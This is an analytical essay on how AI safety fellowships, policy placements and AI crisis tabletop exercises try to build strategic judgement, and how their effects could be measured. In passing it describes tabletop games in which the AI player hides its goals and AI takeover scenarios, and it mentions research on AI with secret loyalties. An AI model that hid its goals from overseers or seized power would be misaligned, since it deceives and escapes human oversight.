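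The length of the lag affects which kind of preparation is worthwhile. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who starts a six-month fellowship in October 2026 would finish about a year before that date, and someone who starts a five-year doctorate then would finish about three and a half years after it. If OpenAI meets its target and AI systems gain strategic judgement within months, the doctorate will come too late to help its holder choose research projects without AI. If they take another ten years to gain it, the doctorate could be very worthwhile. Nobody knows how long the lag will be, so newcomers have some reason to prefer preparation that is useful early and to add to it later.

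People will also need to judge AI-written research for as long as they remain responsible for acting on it. To practise what the agents do worst, a student could read a draft with a dozen criticisms, pick out the two fatal ones, and compare that choice with those of several experienced reviewers. Students could also compare pairs of proposals like those in TASTE, and a programme could test them before and after its teaching. But a single student's score on 92 pairs has the same 10-point margin of error as a model's, so the programme would have to compare whole groups to find out whether the teaching had helped.

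## How research fellowships try to build strategic judgement

Fellowships seldom make comparisons of this kind, and none of the four programmes below appears to have published results from a comparison group. All four try, in different ways, to make people better at deciding what is worth working on. The first is the Research Scholars Programme (RSP) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Refine was an incubator at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The last column covers only Astra's strategy and governance stream.

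| | RSP | Refine | MATS | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it admits | People from many disciplines; about 1 applicant in 20 | Would-be conceptual researchers | Researchers who already have most of the skills | AI safety staff, recent fellows, mid-career professionals |
| Length | 2 years | Part of 2022 | 10-week research phase | 5 months |
| Typical week | Research on topics of one's own, talks, discussion | Reading, exercises, blog posts | Research with a mentor, optional seminars | Research, with meetings with a mentor and a research manager |
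| Practice in strategy | Choosing what to work on | Exercises on how research makes progress | Workshops, debate with mentors and peers | Stating theories of impact, testing plans against real incentives |
| Reported results | Next steps of eight leavers, scholars' own accounts | The organiser chose not to repeat it | Scholars' ratings of the sessions | Over 80% of Astra's first cohort work full-time in AI safety |

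### Two years of freedom

According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute launched the Research Scholars Programme (RSP) in 2018 because many people applied for jobs there, but staff often found them too absorbed in narrow topics and too little interested in connecting their work with anyone else's. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who directed the programme, had also noticed that most of his colleagues had taken a doctorate in something unrelated and then changed direction. He thought people often develop better taste in problems if they have had a chance to step well back and ask what matters (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*). Someone who goes straight into a doctorate may have to specialise before doing that.

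The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme paid its scholars and let them choose their topics. Cotton-Barratt (2020) said in *AMA* that the field mainly needed people who were decent at working out what to do "amongst the innumerable possibilities", and that research was only one use for such people. According to the institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, the organisers expected scholars to leave with views on what the future might look like over tens, thousands or billions of years, and on which technologies were most likely to transform it. Checking whether scholars have such views is much easier than checking whether the views are good.

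Nine people joined from about 150 applications in the first round, and ten from about 250 in the second. These figures come from *What percentage of people would you estimate were chosen from cold applications?*, an online discussion that includes accounts by about 11 of the 19 scholars. One organiser recalled that just under half of the people chosen had been strangers to everyone on the selection committee. Some scholars had several years of experience in physics, medicine or policy, while others had many ideas but no settled thesis topic.

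Most scholars spent the bulk of their time on research, often alone in a library, and the rest on talks, teaching, advising and other people's drafts. One scholar tried to map possible paths to transformative AI. Another examined the claim that a few opportunities to do good account for most of the total benefit.

The organisers provided some structure, including quarterly reviews, an advisory board, a major project in the second year and the option of working in six-week project cycles with something like a supervisor. A scholar who spent the whole first year on six-week projects would finish eight or nine, compared with two if each took six months. This gives more chances to choose a project and see how it goes, but six weeks may be too short to find out whether a hard problem was worth starting.

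Choosing freely is good practice only if people can tell whether they chose well, and some scholars couldn't. One had done self-directed research for a master's thesis in mathematics and expected the RSP to be similar. In mathematics, the scholar had years of experience, a community of peers, a supervisor who suggested which theorem to prove, and a way to establish for certain whether a proof was valid. At Oxford, the scholar had to choose among the methods of every discipline, with little to show whether a paper was good, whether progress was fast enough or whether it was time to change approach. This is one person's account, but it describes well what happens when someone moves from questions with quick feedback to strategic ones.

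Other scholars missed having senior people in their own subject. One gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in a previous job, because the institute gave scholars few reasons to deal with anyone outside it. Another thought the programme had helped much more with personal growth and soft skills than with career or impact. The accounts also include a lot of praise, and one scholar called joining the best career decision available at the time. The project manager published these accounts while recruiting for the next cohort and left out some of the questions, so the praise is more suspect than the complaints.

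Scholars who asked for more structure sometimes got it. Cotton-Barratt invited them to challenge how the programme worked, and changed it when they persuaded him. Sandberg came to a similar view about the whole institute, which had given little weight to plans and hierarchy. He thought flexible structure was better than little structure, and that an organisation needs more structure as it grows.

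The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* describes what eight of the ten scholars who left in autumn 2020 did next. Three took posts at the institute, one in AI safety, one in biotechnology research and one as manager of the RSP. Of the other five, one joined a technology think tank, one took a postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics, one started a doctorate, one started a master's degree, and one had a $200,000 grant to run a new research institute. The three internal posts are slightly better evidence of good judgement than the others, because the employers had watched those scholars work for up to two years. But people who have worked together for that long also tend to agree with one another, which makes it hard for an employer to tell good judgement from agreement.

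The programme had little time to produce more results. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. Most of the junior researchers eventually left, and the institute closed in April 2024.

The best argument for freedom is that scholars practise choosing what to work on, as strategists have to do. Fellows who join a mentor's project skip that choice. But freedom probably suits people who already have a lot of drive, and the institute selected for drive both on entry and when contracts ended. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired, and a former member told him that its success had depended on rare people and a particular culture rather than any form of organisation. Cotton-Barratt himself could imagine concluding after ten years that scholars would have achieved more without the programme, perhaps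 because the ordinary pressures of academic life had turned out to be surprisingly good for motivation, or because the scholars had become too inward-looking.

### Refine's short cut

Refine tried to get people to independent research much faster. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers don't have to master mathematics and philosophy first, because a lot of good conceptual work uses only the basics of both. They can also pick up the machine learning they need as they go. Lack of feedback was a more serious obstacle. Established researchers got little feedback on the main online forum for alignment research, and newcomers got almost none. Most of the useful criticism came from asking other researchers, and newcomers usually didn't know any.

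Participants began with a week of reading, discussion and exercises on how knowledge develops. One topic was productive mistakes, ideas that turn out to be wrong but still teach a field something. Participants then wrote blog posts that anyone could criticise. The programme was an organised attempt to train people as what MATS calls Connectors, who by most accounts learn through years of argument.

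Refine ended after one cohort. In Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine*, Shimi wrote that he had no plans for another in the foreseeable future. He explained that aiming the programme fully at its target would have taken more effort, and that MATS was already doing well at expanding conceptual research and seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas.

Refine's end is only weak evidence against teaching by exercises. The programme aimed to produce new researchers with original agendas, which few people ever develop. Suppose one newcomer in twenty could find a promising new direction within a year, given excellent teaching. A group of ten would then have a 60 per cent chance of finding none, so even an excellent programme would probably fail. Participants are much more likely to improve on an existing approach, which is useful but not what Refine was meant to produce. Nobody compared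 the participants with similar people who spent the same months reading and blogging at home.

Exercises have some advantages over an original research agenda, because a tutor can mark them within days, give the same one to many people, and repeat it later to see who has improved. The forecasting experiments showed that less than an hour of teaching can help when the skill is narrow and the score is clear. Finding original problems is a broad skill with no clear score, so good results in forecasting are a poor guide to how well exercises in it would work.

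### Learning from a mentor

MATS relies more on apprenticeship. yams and colleagues think the interaction between scholar and mentor is the most valuable part of the programme, and that everything else exists to support it. The research phase lasts only ten weeks, and the skills the field needs usually take years to develop, so they think much depends on finding the right people. MATS considers it more reliable to pick applicants who are 90 per cent of the way there than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. Some mentors interview more than a tenth of their applicants and base their choice mainly on those interviews.

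An apprentice can pick up judgement that the mentor couldn't write down, and hears about mistakes before losing months to them. But ten weeks is a short time for this. A scholar who predicts the mentor's answers to three questions a week makes only 30 predictions, compared with 750 in five years. The scholar also sees only one person's judgement. Cotton-Barratt compared mentoring to a thousand small skills, and thought people often do better with several strong mentors because each is good at different parts of mentoring.

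Another weakness of apprenticeship as preparation for strategy is that the mentor has usually made the largest strategic decision before the scholar arrives. A scholar on an interpretability project learns to choose between experiments, but doesn't have to decide whether interpretability is worth the ten weeks. A mentor can make up for some of this by explaining how they chose the agenda and what would make them give it up.

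MATS has also tried teaching scholars in groups, with mixed success. Scholars in the third round, when seminars were compulsory, rated them lower than scholars in the next two rounds, when they were optional. Scholars also gave lower ratings to an introductory AI safety course when MATS made the reading and discussion groups compulsory. Attendance at optional sessions fell over time as scholars gave priority to their projects. The fourth round had far more seminars than the fifth, and scholars rated them lower, partly because MATS kept its best speakers for the fifth. yams and colleagues concluded that scholars know what is best for them, and decided to offer fewer sessions.

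The ratings don't really support that conclusion. Suppose half the scholars would give a seminar 8 out of 10 and the other half would give it 4. The average is 6 if everyone has to attend, but 8 if only the first half turns up, although the seminar is the same. Even a fair rating would measure how much people valued the session, not how much they learned. MATS may still be right to make seminars optional, because they take time away from research.

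In the winter of 2022–23, MATS taught strategy directly through workshops on breaking problems into parts and identifying a research strategy, and its staff gave scholars individual help with both. The methods it tries to teach include working backwards from a threat model to something one person can do now. Another is to propose a solution, look for a way to break it, repair it and repeat. A third is to imagine having unlimited computing power and ask what remains of the problem. If a model could still deceive its users, for example, solving the problem takes more than computing power. People can learn each method in an afternoon, but learning when to use it may take much longer.

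In 2024, MATS decided to favour Iterators in admissions because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It thought Connectors gained little from standard courses, and wanted to offer them something more like a residency than a bootcamp, with plenty of contact with experienced people and less pressure to produce something quickly. But a ten-week phase is very short for a residency, and a programme that selects for fast experimenters will naturally be better at producing them than at producing Connectors.

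By 2026 MATS had a track for strategy and forecasting. MATS's *Benjamin Chang, Eli Rose* describes places in that track working with Chang and Rose, the founders of a new research organisation. The organisation studies whether any AI capability plausible within twenty years could destroy the United States as completely as a large nuclear war. Chang and Rose's only firm requirement is demonstrated analytic skill. They select mainly on answers to open-ended essay questions, for which applicants can use any sources and take as long as they like. They say the questions resemble the work, and that anyone who thinks they would be fun to answer should apply.

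Essays like these probably reveal more about strategic judgement than a CV or a coding test. But they favour people who can spare a fortnight to write them, and the marks depend on what two founders consider clear thinking. Chang and Rose use the essays to decide whom to admit. If they also set similar questions at the end of the fellowship, they could begin to see what the fellows had learned.

### Astra's mixture

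Constellation says it created its strategy stream because the organisations in its building kept asking for strong strategic thinking and the initiative to act on it. It says even graduates of established AI safety programmes often lack these at the level a full-time job requires. Constellation has an interest in this claim because it supports the case for another programme. In 2024 most employers told MATS they wanted fast experimenters or managers, though by the end of 2025 they expected to need more strategic judgement within two to five years. If Constellation is right about these candidates, mentoring on a technical project doesn't reliably produce strategic judgement.

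The stream has more than 25 mentors, some of them at grantmakers and think tanks, and is meant for three groups. The first is people with several years in AI safety who want to work on a poorly defined problem, such as how countries could verify an AI agreement. They can work without a mentor. The second is junior people who have already shown strategic ability, for instance in an earlier fellowship. The third is mid-career people from fields such as law or national security who already know something about AI safety. All of them meet experienced strategists, and Constellation says experts in the field make more than 300 visits a week to its centre.

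Fellows are also supposed to get structured practice in stating a theory of impact (much the same as a theory of change) and exercises that test a strategy against the real incentives of policymakers and AI companies. Suppose a fellow proposes that outside inspectors should work inside every large AI company. Someone who has worked at one of these companies could ask who there would gain from agreeing, and what they would lose if a release were delayed. The fellow then has to find a version the company would accept, or name someone with the power to require inspections. A good critic can tell at once whether the fellow has thought about this. It is harder to know whether the company would really agree, though a former employee can make a better guess than an outsider.

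Cotton-Barratt's experience is a reason not to push this practice too far. He started the RSP with a theory of change that was mostly in his head. He saw that an explicit one makes a plan easier to criticise and mistakes easier to notice. But he also thought that the best written version can be "dumber than your real internal sense of it", and that people may then follow it instead. He suggested discussing theories of change a lot without requiring anyone to settle on an answer. That seems sensible for experienced strategists with good instincts, but newcomers may not have good instincts yet, and a mentor can't correct reasoning that they keep in their heads.

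Astra's best-known result is AI 2027, which grew out of a scenario that two fellows in the first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, started writing with Daniel Kokotajlo. Its numerical predictions for 2025 were fairly accurate, and former fellows also helped found the AI Futures Project, which published it. Astra can reasonably claim some credit for this. However, a fellowship can produce excellent work by introducing the right people and paying them to work together, even if nobody's judgement improves. AI 2027 is also little evidence of how much the other fellows benefited, because people would remember it even if Astra had been ineffective for the rest of the cohort.

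Fellows mostly credit the people they met. One who now runs a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says on Constellation's website that their mentor there "taught me a lot about doing good research". Another, Joe Kwon, says feedback from clear conceptual thinkers helped him write a research agenda on AI systems with secret loyalties. Constellation picked these statements to attract applicants. The new strategy stream began only in September 2026, so it's too early to judge the exercises.

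### Who would have found a job anyway

Astra's figure of over 80 per cent covers its whole first cohort, including people who did technical research. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. These organisations can be selective, so the fellows must be capable, but they may have been just as capable when they applied.

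A selection effect is a good result that comes from whom a programme admitted rather than what it taught them. Suppose a programme reports that 80 per cent of its fellows find jobs in the field. How much it contributed depends on what share of equally good applicants whom it rejected also find them. If 70 per cent do, the programme added ten percentage points. If 40 per cent do, it added forty, and if 80 per cent do, it added nothing.

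The difference matters to a funder. Five months of Astra's stipend comes to $42,000 per fellow, before counting mentors' time or office space. If 80 per cent of fellows find jobs, the stipends cost $52,500 for each fellow who does. If the programme raised the share who enter the field by only ten percentage points, the stipends would cost $420,000 for each person who wouldn't otherwise have entered. At forty points, they would cost $105,000. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for Astra.

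Even the ten points could overstate the programme's effect. AI safety organisations say they lack senior people to supervise juniors, so some can hire only a fixed number of them. If a fellow gets one of those jobs in place of another applicant, the programme hasn't increased the number of people in the field, though it may still be worthwhile if the fellow is better at the job. On the other hand, a programme could have no effect on the final employment rate and still get people into useful work a year earlier, which is valuable to anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

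A programme that selects carefully will tend to look good because of whom it admits. Constellation asks applicants for two references, preferably including one from its own network, and some mentors set work tests before the interview. Anyone who passes all this is already close to being employable in AI safety, as are MATS applicants who are 90 per cent of the way there. It makes sense for the programmes to choose such people, but the better they are at choosing, the harder it is to judge their teaching by their alumni's careers.

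Of the four programmes, only the RSP is known to have tried comparing its scholars with people who did not take part. Cotton-Barratt said in 2020 that the organisers looked at where scholars went next and how useful their work was, asked them what they would otherwise have done, and compared them with some people who had nearly joined. He did not plan to publish the results, because there were so few scholars that readers could have identified individuals.

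The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway. Some people narrowly miss joining because they are slightly weaker candidates, which would make the programme look better than it was. Others turn down an offer, perhaps for something more attractive, which would make the programme look worse. A few applicants had declined offers from the RSP. With 19 scholars in the first two cohorts, one or two exceptional careers in either group could also have changed the result.

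### How to find out what fellows learn

Choosing some applicants by lottery would solve most of these problems. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes a six-week remote programme whose organisers interviewed about 50 people and ended up with 27 fellows. The organisers of a programme this size could admit the ten people they were surest about, reject the ten weakest, and draw lots among the other 30 for the remaining 17 places. The 17 winners and 13 losers would differ only by chance at the start, so a large enough difference later would be due to the programme.

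A lottery probably wouldn't turn away many better people, though organisers may object that it would, because it would involve only the applicants in the middle. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed little more than half the time about ordinary research proposals, and selectors may find it just as hard to rank applicants who are close together. Most applicants who lost the lottery would do something useful instead, including other fellowships, but the comparison would still show funders what a programme adds to what people would have done without it. The main limitation is that the results would apply to borderline applicants, and the strongest ones might gain more or less.

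Organisers should measure judgement as well as employment, both because judgement is what they want to improve and because a study of it could need fewer people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in employment from 70 to 80 per cent, a study would need about 290 people in each group, which would take a small fellowship decades. Essay scores contain more information than whether someone has a job. If the programme raised them by half a standard deviation, about 63 people in each group would be enough. Setting a similar essay at the start would allow for people's existing ability. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.7, the study would need about 32 people in each group, which the lottery above could supply in three rounds.

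The essays could be like those that Chang and Rose set, with a time limit so that people with more free time don't have an advantage. As in the experiment on disentanglement proposed earlier, the markers shouldn't know who wrote each essay. They should also come from outside the programme, because otherwise fellows might get higher marks for repeating its vocabulary and favourite opinions. It would help to add some forecasts about AI that resolve within a year, since these can be scored against what happens rather than by a marker's opinion.

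A programme that refuses to use a lottery for admission could still use one to compare teaching methods. Astra, for instance, could randomly assign half of its fellows to the exercises on incentives during the first two months, while the others spent the same hours with their mentors or on research they chose. All the fellows would already have passed the same selection process, so selection couldn't explain a difference between the halves. One cohort would probably be too small to give a clear answer, but results from several cohorts could be combined if they all took the same test. After the test, the fellows who had missed the exercises could do them in the remaining three months.

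## Policy placements and tabletop exercises

Someone marking a fellow's essay can judge whether a policy proposal makes sense, but not whether a particular committee would take it up. That depends on who can block the proposal, what they want this year and how much time is left before a vote. These things are hard to learn from reading, and governance employers often expect applicants to have learned them through internships in government. Some policy programmes therefore place people in policy offices, while others run tabletop exercises in which participants spend an afternoon responding to an invented crisis.

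### A year in a government office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington. Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work in an executive agency, a congressional office or a think tank, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce and Senate committees. Applicants don't need policy experience, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a call for applications. Before the placement, fellows take ten weeks of part-time remote policy training, and Horizon provides mentorship and helps them find a host.

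Fellows have to learn mostly on the job. Even at ten hours a week, the training would take only 100 hours, which is enough to explain which agencies exist and how a bill moves through Congress. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Fellows can also ask people who have done similar jobs. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the community of other fellows and alumni at more than 100.

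A policy placement gives a fellow quick feedback on whether a policy can pass, but very little on whether it should. For example, a fellow on a Senate committee might draft an amendment requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. Within a day, a colleague may point out that another committee has authority over the subject. Within a week, a company's lobbyist may ask what counts as serious. After a few months, the fellow will know whether the amendment is in the bill, but it could take five years to find out whether the reports make accidents rarer.

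Placements also keep people's knowledge up to date. The *2025 Year in Review* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes policy emphasis moving towards innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI. A course written in January 2025 might have been out of date by December, whereas someone working in a congressional office would have noticed the change during meetings.

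Horizon's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advert, says that the institute has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is training and placing another 35 in 2026. It reports a placement rate of 100 per cent and says a large majority of alumni stay in policy or public service. The placement rate is weak evidence about the training, because Horizon pays the fellows and their hosts get a specialist for free. The share of alumni who stay is better evidence, since by then somebody else has to pay them. But the advert gives no figure for it, and there is a selection effect, because people who apply to work in government probably already want to stay there.

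TechCongress uses a similar model but works only with Congress. Since 2016 it has placed engineers and other technologists with members and committees, usually for about a year and after a short orientation. Working in one institution should help fellows learn its procedures well, while Horizon's fellows can compare what they learn across several. TechCongress has the same difficulty showing results, because offices are usually pleased to have a free technologist, and their approval doesn't show how much the technologist's judgement improved.

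Horizon may be able to measure this more easily in its Career Accelerator, a part-time programme that runs from September 2026 to May 2027. The programme has four to six weeks of optional online modules, at a few hours a week, and selection can include a brief, paid work test (Horizon, 2026). Horizon could set a similar test in May and have people outside the programme mark both tests. It also invites its strongest rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington. If they took the second test as well, they would make a fairly good comparison group, though the workshop might teach them something too.

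### Three months of policy research

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and IAPS run research fellowships instead, which usually last about three months. Fellows write about a policy question under a mentor and normally learn the methods during the project. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists developing talent and producing analysis as the organisation's two ways of helping decision-makers. That year, its researchers studied, among other questions, what data governments need to understand AI's effects on the economy.

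A research fellow has time to ask whether a policy is a good idea, while an aide facing an imminent vote may not. But the fellow may never find out whether a government office could use the answer. Research fellowships and policy placements would probably work well in sequence, with the research first, because people can defend an independent view in a busy office more easily if they have already spent some months forming one.

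Fellows' later careers are as hard to interpret here as in other fellowships. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists Romeo Dean, whose work on AI 2027 counts in Astra's favour, as a former IAPS fellow, so both programmes can claim him as a success.

### Who pays for the advisers

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying through Horizon for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics objected that a private funder with strong views about catastrophic risk was gaining influence over the people who write the rules. Some also feared that rules designed around those risks would favour the largest AI companies. Horizon replies that it takes no positions on policy, and that its funders neither choose the fellows nor direct their work.

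Other institutions give similar assurances. RAND, an American policy research organisation that also runs a technology policy fellowship, lists Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the donors to its work on the geopolitics of AGI. It says donors have no influence over its findings.

Such rules can prevent a funder from giving instructions, but a funder can have influence without them by choosing which programme to pay for, because the programme then chooses whom to admit. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants consider catastrophic risk the most important issue in AI, and a selection committee is twice as likely to admit them as other applicants, perhaps because they know the subject better. They would make up 46 per cent of the cohort, even if nobody had asked for that or broken a rule.

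The people involved also tend to know and recommend one another. The AI Futures Project recommends Horizon, RAND's fellowship and MATS to people who want to get involved. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, describes Horizon as bridging a gap between technical experts and government. RAND lists Founders Pledge among those who made or recommended gifts to its AGI work. Such ties are common in a small field, and none of these is improper.

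Congress would be open to outside influence even without fellows, because offices with no technical staff would still get advice from lobbyists, whose employers have interests of their own. An office can also ignore a fellow whose advice it dislikes. The objection seems strongest to me where several neighbouring offices rely on fellows from one programme.

They would then get much the same view of the risks from advisers who appear independent of one another. Published admission criteria and more funders with different priorities would reduce that problem.

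### How a tabletop exercise runs

Few people will experience an AI emergency during a one-year placement. A tabletop exercise is meant to simulate one. Participants role-play a crisis and make decisions as governments, companies or other actors would. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes how a local session works. The facilitator first introduces a scenario set in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Each participant takes a role, such as the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, or the AIs themselves. Participants are supposed to act as their assigned actor realistically would, given what it knows and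 wants.

Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months in the game. Players negotiate and announce what they will do. The facilitator, called "Reality", decides what happens, plays the rest of the world, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. A four-hour session has at most eight turns, so it can cover no more than two years.

Much of the difficulty comes from hidden information. The safety team may have doubts that the company's leaders haven't passed on to the government, and the AI may have goals that no other player knows about. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing the AI, a role that began with an instruction to roll some dice. He pointed out that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would come up with. The exercise is therefore better practice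 for dealing with other people during an AI crisis than for anticipating the AI.

The facilitator's rulings, which designers call adjudication, can decide the game. Suppose China's player tries to steal the company's model once in each of four turns. If the facilitator gives each attempt a one-in-ten chance, at least one succeeds in 34 per cent of games. At one in three, this rises to 80 per cent. The players see only the dice, and may leave strongly believing that theft is almost inevitable, or that it hardly ever works, because of odds the facilitator chose in a few seconds.

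Adjudicators can also be under pressure to produce the desired result. According to the usual account of a Japanese navy wargame in May 1942, the umpire ruled from a dice roll that two of Japan's aircraft carriers had been sunk during the planned attack on Midway. Admiral Matome Ugaki overruled the umpire and reduced the damage. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle a month later.

In a debrief after the last turn, players leave their roles and explain what they knew, what they wanted and why they acted as they did. Much of the learning may happen here. For example, the player who ran the US government might discover that the safety team had been waiting to be asked about its test results.

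### What players tend to do

Intelligence Rising is an older exercise, designed by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says it is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. The exercise has had five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. Teams usually play governments such as the United States and China, or technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each round they negotiate, develop technologies and choose actions, and then the facilitator describes the consequences.

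*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally ended up in a race and emphasised safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system.

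The AI Futures Project describes similar events. Most of its games end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a world war. In some games, governments hardly react and the leading company takes over their power.

Some of these results reflect the exercise's design rather than the players' choices. Asking someone to play a company in an AI race strongly hints that they should race. The companies' habit of telling governments one thing and doing another is more interesting, because players apparently chose it themselves, although they may have been copying what they had read about real companies. The frequencies also aren't forecasts, because they depend on the starting scenario. The project's exercise originally began in April 2027 with a superhuman coder that China had already stolen. If that scenario had a one-in-four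 chance of occurring and one game in ten ended in war, the chance of war by this route would be 2.5 per cent rather than 10, even if every player behaved exactly as the real government would.

It is also hard to tell what it means when no player tries a strategy. When a reader suggested strategies that characters in AI 2027 could have used, the project replied that none had come up in its wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Thirty sessions cover only a small sample of what governments might try, especially when many players come from the same circles.

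No one appears to have published a test of players' judgement before and after either exercise. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising could see what players did during the game, but not what they would do differently a year later. The AI Futures Project says many participants found its exercise helpful for their thinking, and its players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. One player who had also tried a 90-minute game thought the shorter game taught about as much as a session of more than six hours. These are players' impressions of what they learned, and in the experiments on bias, people who had learned to name a mistake often kept making it.

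### Exercises for governments

Governments now use these methods too. The UK AI Security Institute says it ran several exercises and briefings in 2025, with national security partners and across government, to help teams plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. In the United States, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players formed a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and recommended a response. Repeating the scenario helps because if four separate groups all overlook an option, one group's personalities are unlikely to be the reason.

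*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download and run.

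The second turn is clever teaching. Officials had just worked out how to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, and now the same approach didn't work because there was no longer one company that could switch the model off. They had to ask why their first plan had depended on the developer. A reading list could include both situations, but readers wouldn't have committed to a plan before seeing it fail.

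The officials recommended several preparations. Some of them follow closely from what the designers had put in the scenario:

| Part of the scenario | What the officials recommended |
|---|---|
| Nobody could reliably assess the model except its developer | Governments should be able to evaluate AI risks independently |
| Governments knew only what the developer chose to tell them | Set up regular information flows, using public funding as leverage |
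| The models and the attacks crossed borders | Prepare international arrangements that can start quickly |

These recommendations may be excellent, but three groups agreeing on them is weak evidence, because all three were given the same problem. Other findings depended more on the officials' own knowledge and experience. They debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They also noticed that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was. If officials responsible for these matters couldn't say what would count as a crisis, their governments probably do have a gap, and an exercise can find such gaps even if its scenario never happens.

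### What military colleges have learned

Armed forces have taught strategy this way for much longer. Officers have a saying that one should train for certainty and educate for uncertainty. People often credit it to General Peter Schoomaker, who led US Special Operations Command in the late 1990s. The Canadian military historian Ronald Haycock put the idea more fully in a 2001 article for the Canadian Military Journal, describing training as a predictable response to a predictable situation and education as a reasoned response to an unpredictable one.

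Military staff colleges typically take mid-career officers away from their jobs for most of a year to study history, politics and past campaigns, and to play wargames. By then the officers have at least ten years of experience to connect with the reading. AI safety fellowships rarely offer this combination of experience and study. They mostly take younger people for a few months, and the field has few past crises to study.

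The US Naval War College has the best-known record. Its students played hundreds of games between the world wars, many of them about a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet in that war, later said that these games had prepared the navy for everything except the kamikaze attacks. That overstates their value. American officers had badly underestimated the range of Japan's best torpedo, for example, and the navy lost ships to it in night battles off Guadalcanal. The games could not have corrected this mistake, because the players didn't know how the torpedo performed. They were probably more useful for showing the scale of the problem, such as how far a fleet would have to carry its own fuel and repair equipment.

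We can't tell, even from this long record, how much a college improves judgement. Armed forces generally send officers they already consider promising, so the graduates' later success may partly reflect selection, and nobody can compare the same war with and without them. Commanders who learned the wrong lessons from a game also had little reason to talk about it afterwards.

Controlled studies have found more modest benefits. Traci Sitzmann's 2011 meta-analysis of computer simulation games for adult learners found that they raised knowledge and skills by roughly a tenth compared with other instruction, and confidence by about a fifth. The games worked better as a supplement to other teaching than alone. When the comparison group also got active instruction, it learned more than the players did. Sitzmann also found strong signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Most of these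 games were not about strategy, but they raised confidence more than knowledge, which is a reason to be wary when players say an exercise changed how they think.

Role-play has done better at predicting decisions. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts and asked how each had ended. People who only thought about the question did about as well as guessing. Groups of students who acted out the roles reached the real decision about six times in ten, roughly twice as often. Acting a role seems to make people feel pressures that they overlook when they reason about both sides from outside. The finding is encouraging for AI exercises, but Green's participants had a list of possible outcomes, and the conflicts involved familiar kinds of people and organisations. Nobody knows whether role-play can predict the decisions of an actor such as a superintelligence.

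### When the scenario does the persuading

The main danger of a good tabletop exercise is that players come to believe its premises. A player who has spent four hours trying to stop an AI takeover will remember the takeover, but may forget that the facilitator's rules set the fast pace of AI progress.

A game should change a player's opinion about the real world only as far as its events are evidence about that world. In probability theory, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the rules would produce a superintelligence whatever the real world is like, seeing one in the game is equally likely either way, so the multiplier is 1 and the player's opinion about superintelligence should not change. A player who arrives thinking the chance is 20 per cent and leaves thinking it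 is 40 has multiplied the odds by about 2.7 without any evidence. But if a former White House official plays the president and refuses to act on a warning, that refusal is some evidence about presidents, because the rules didn't require it.

Detail makes the problem worse. A story with five steps, each 70 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, has only a 17 per cent chance of coming true as told. It can feel much more likely to someone who has just played through all five.

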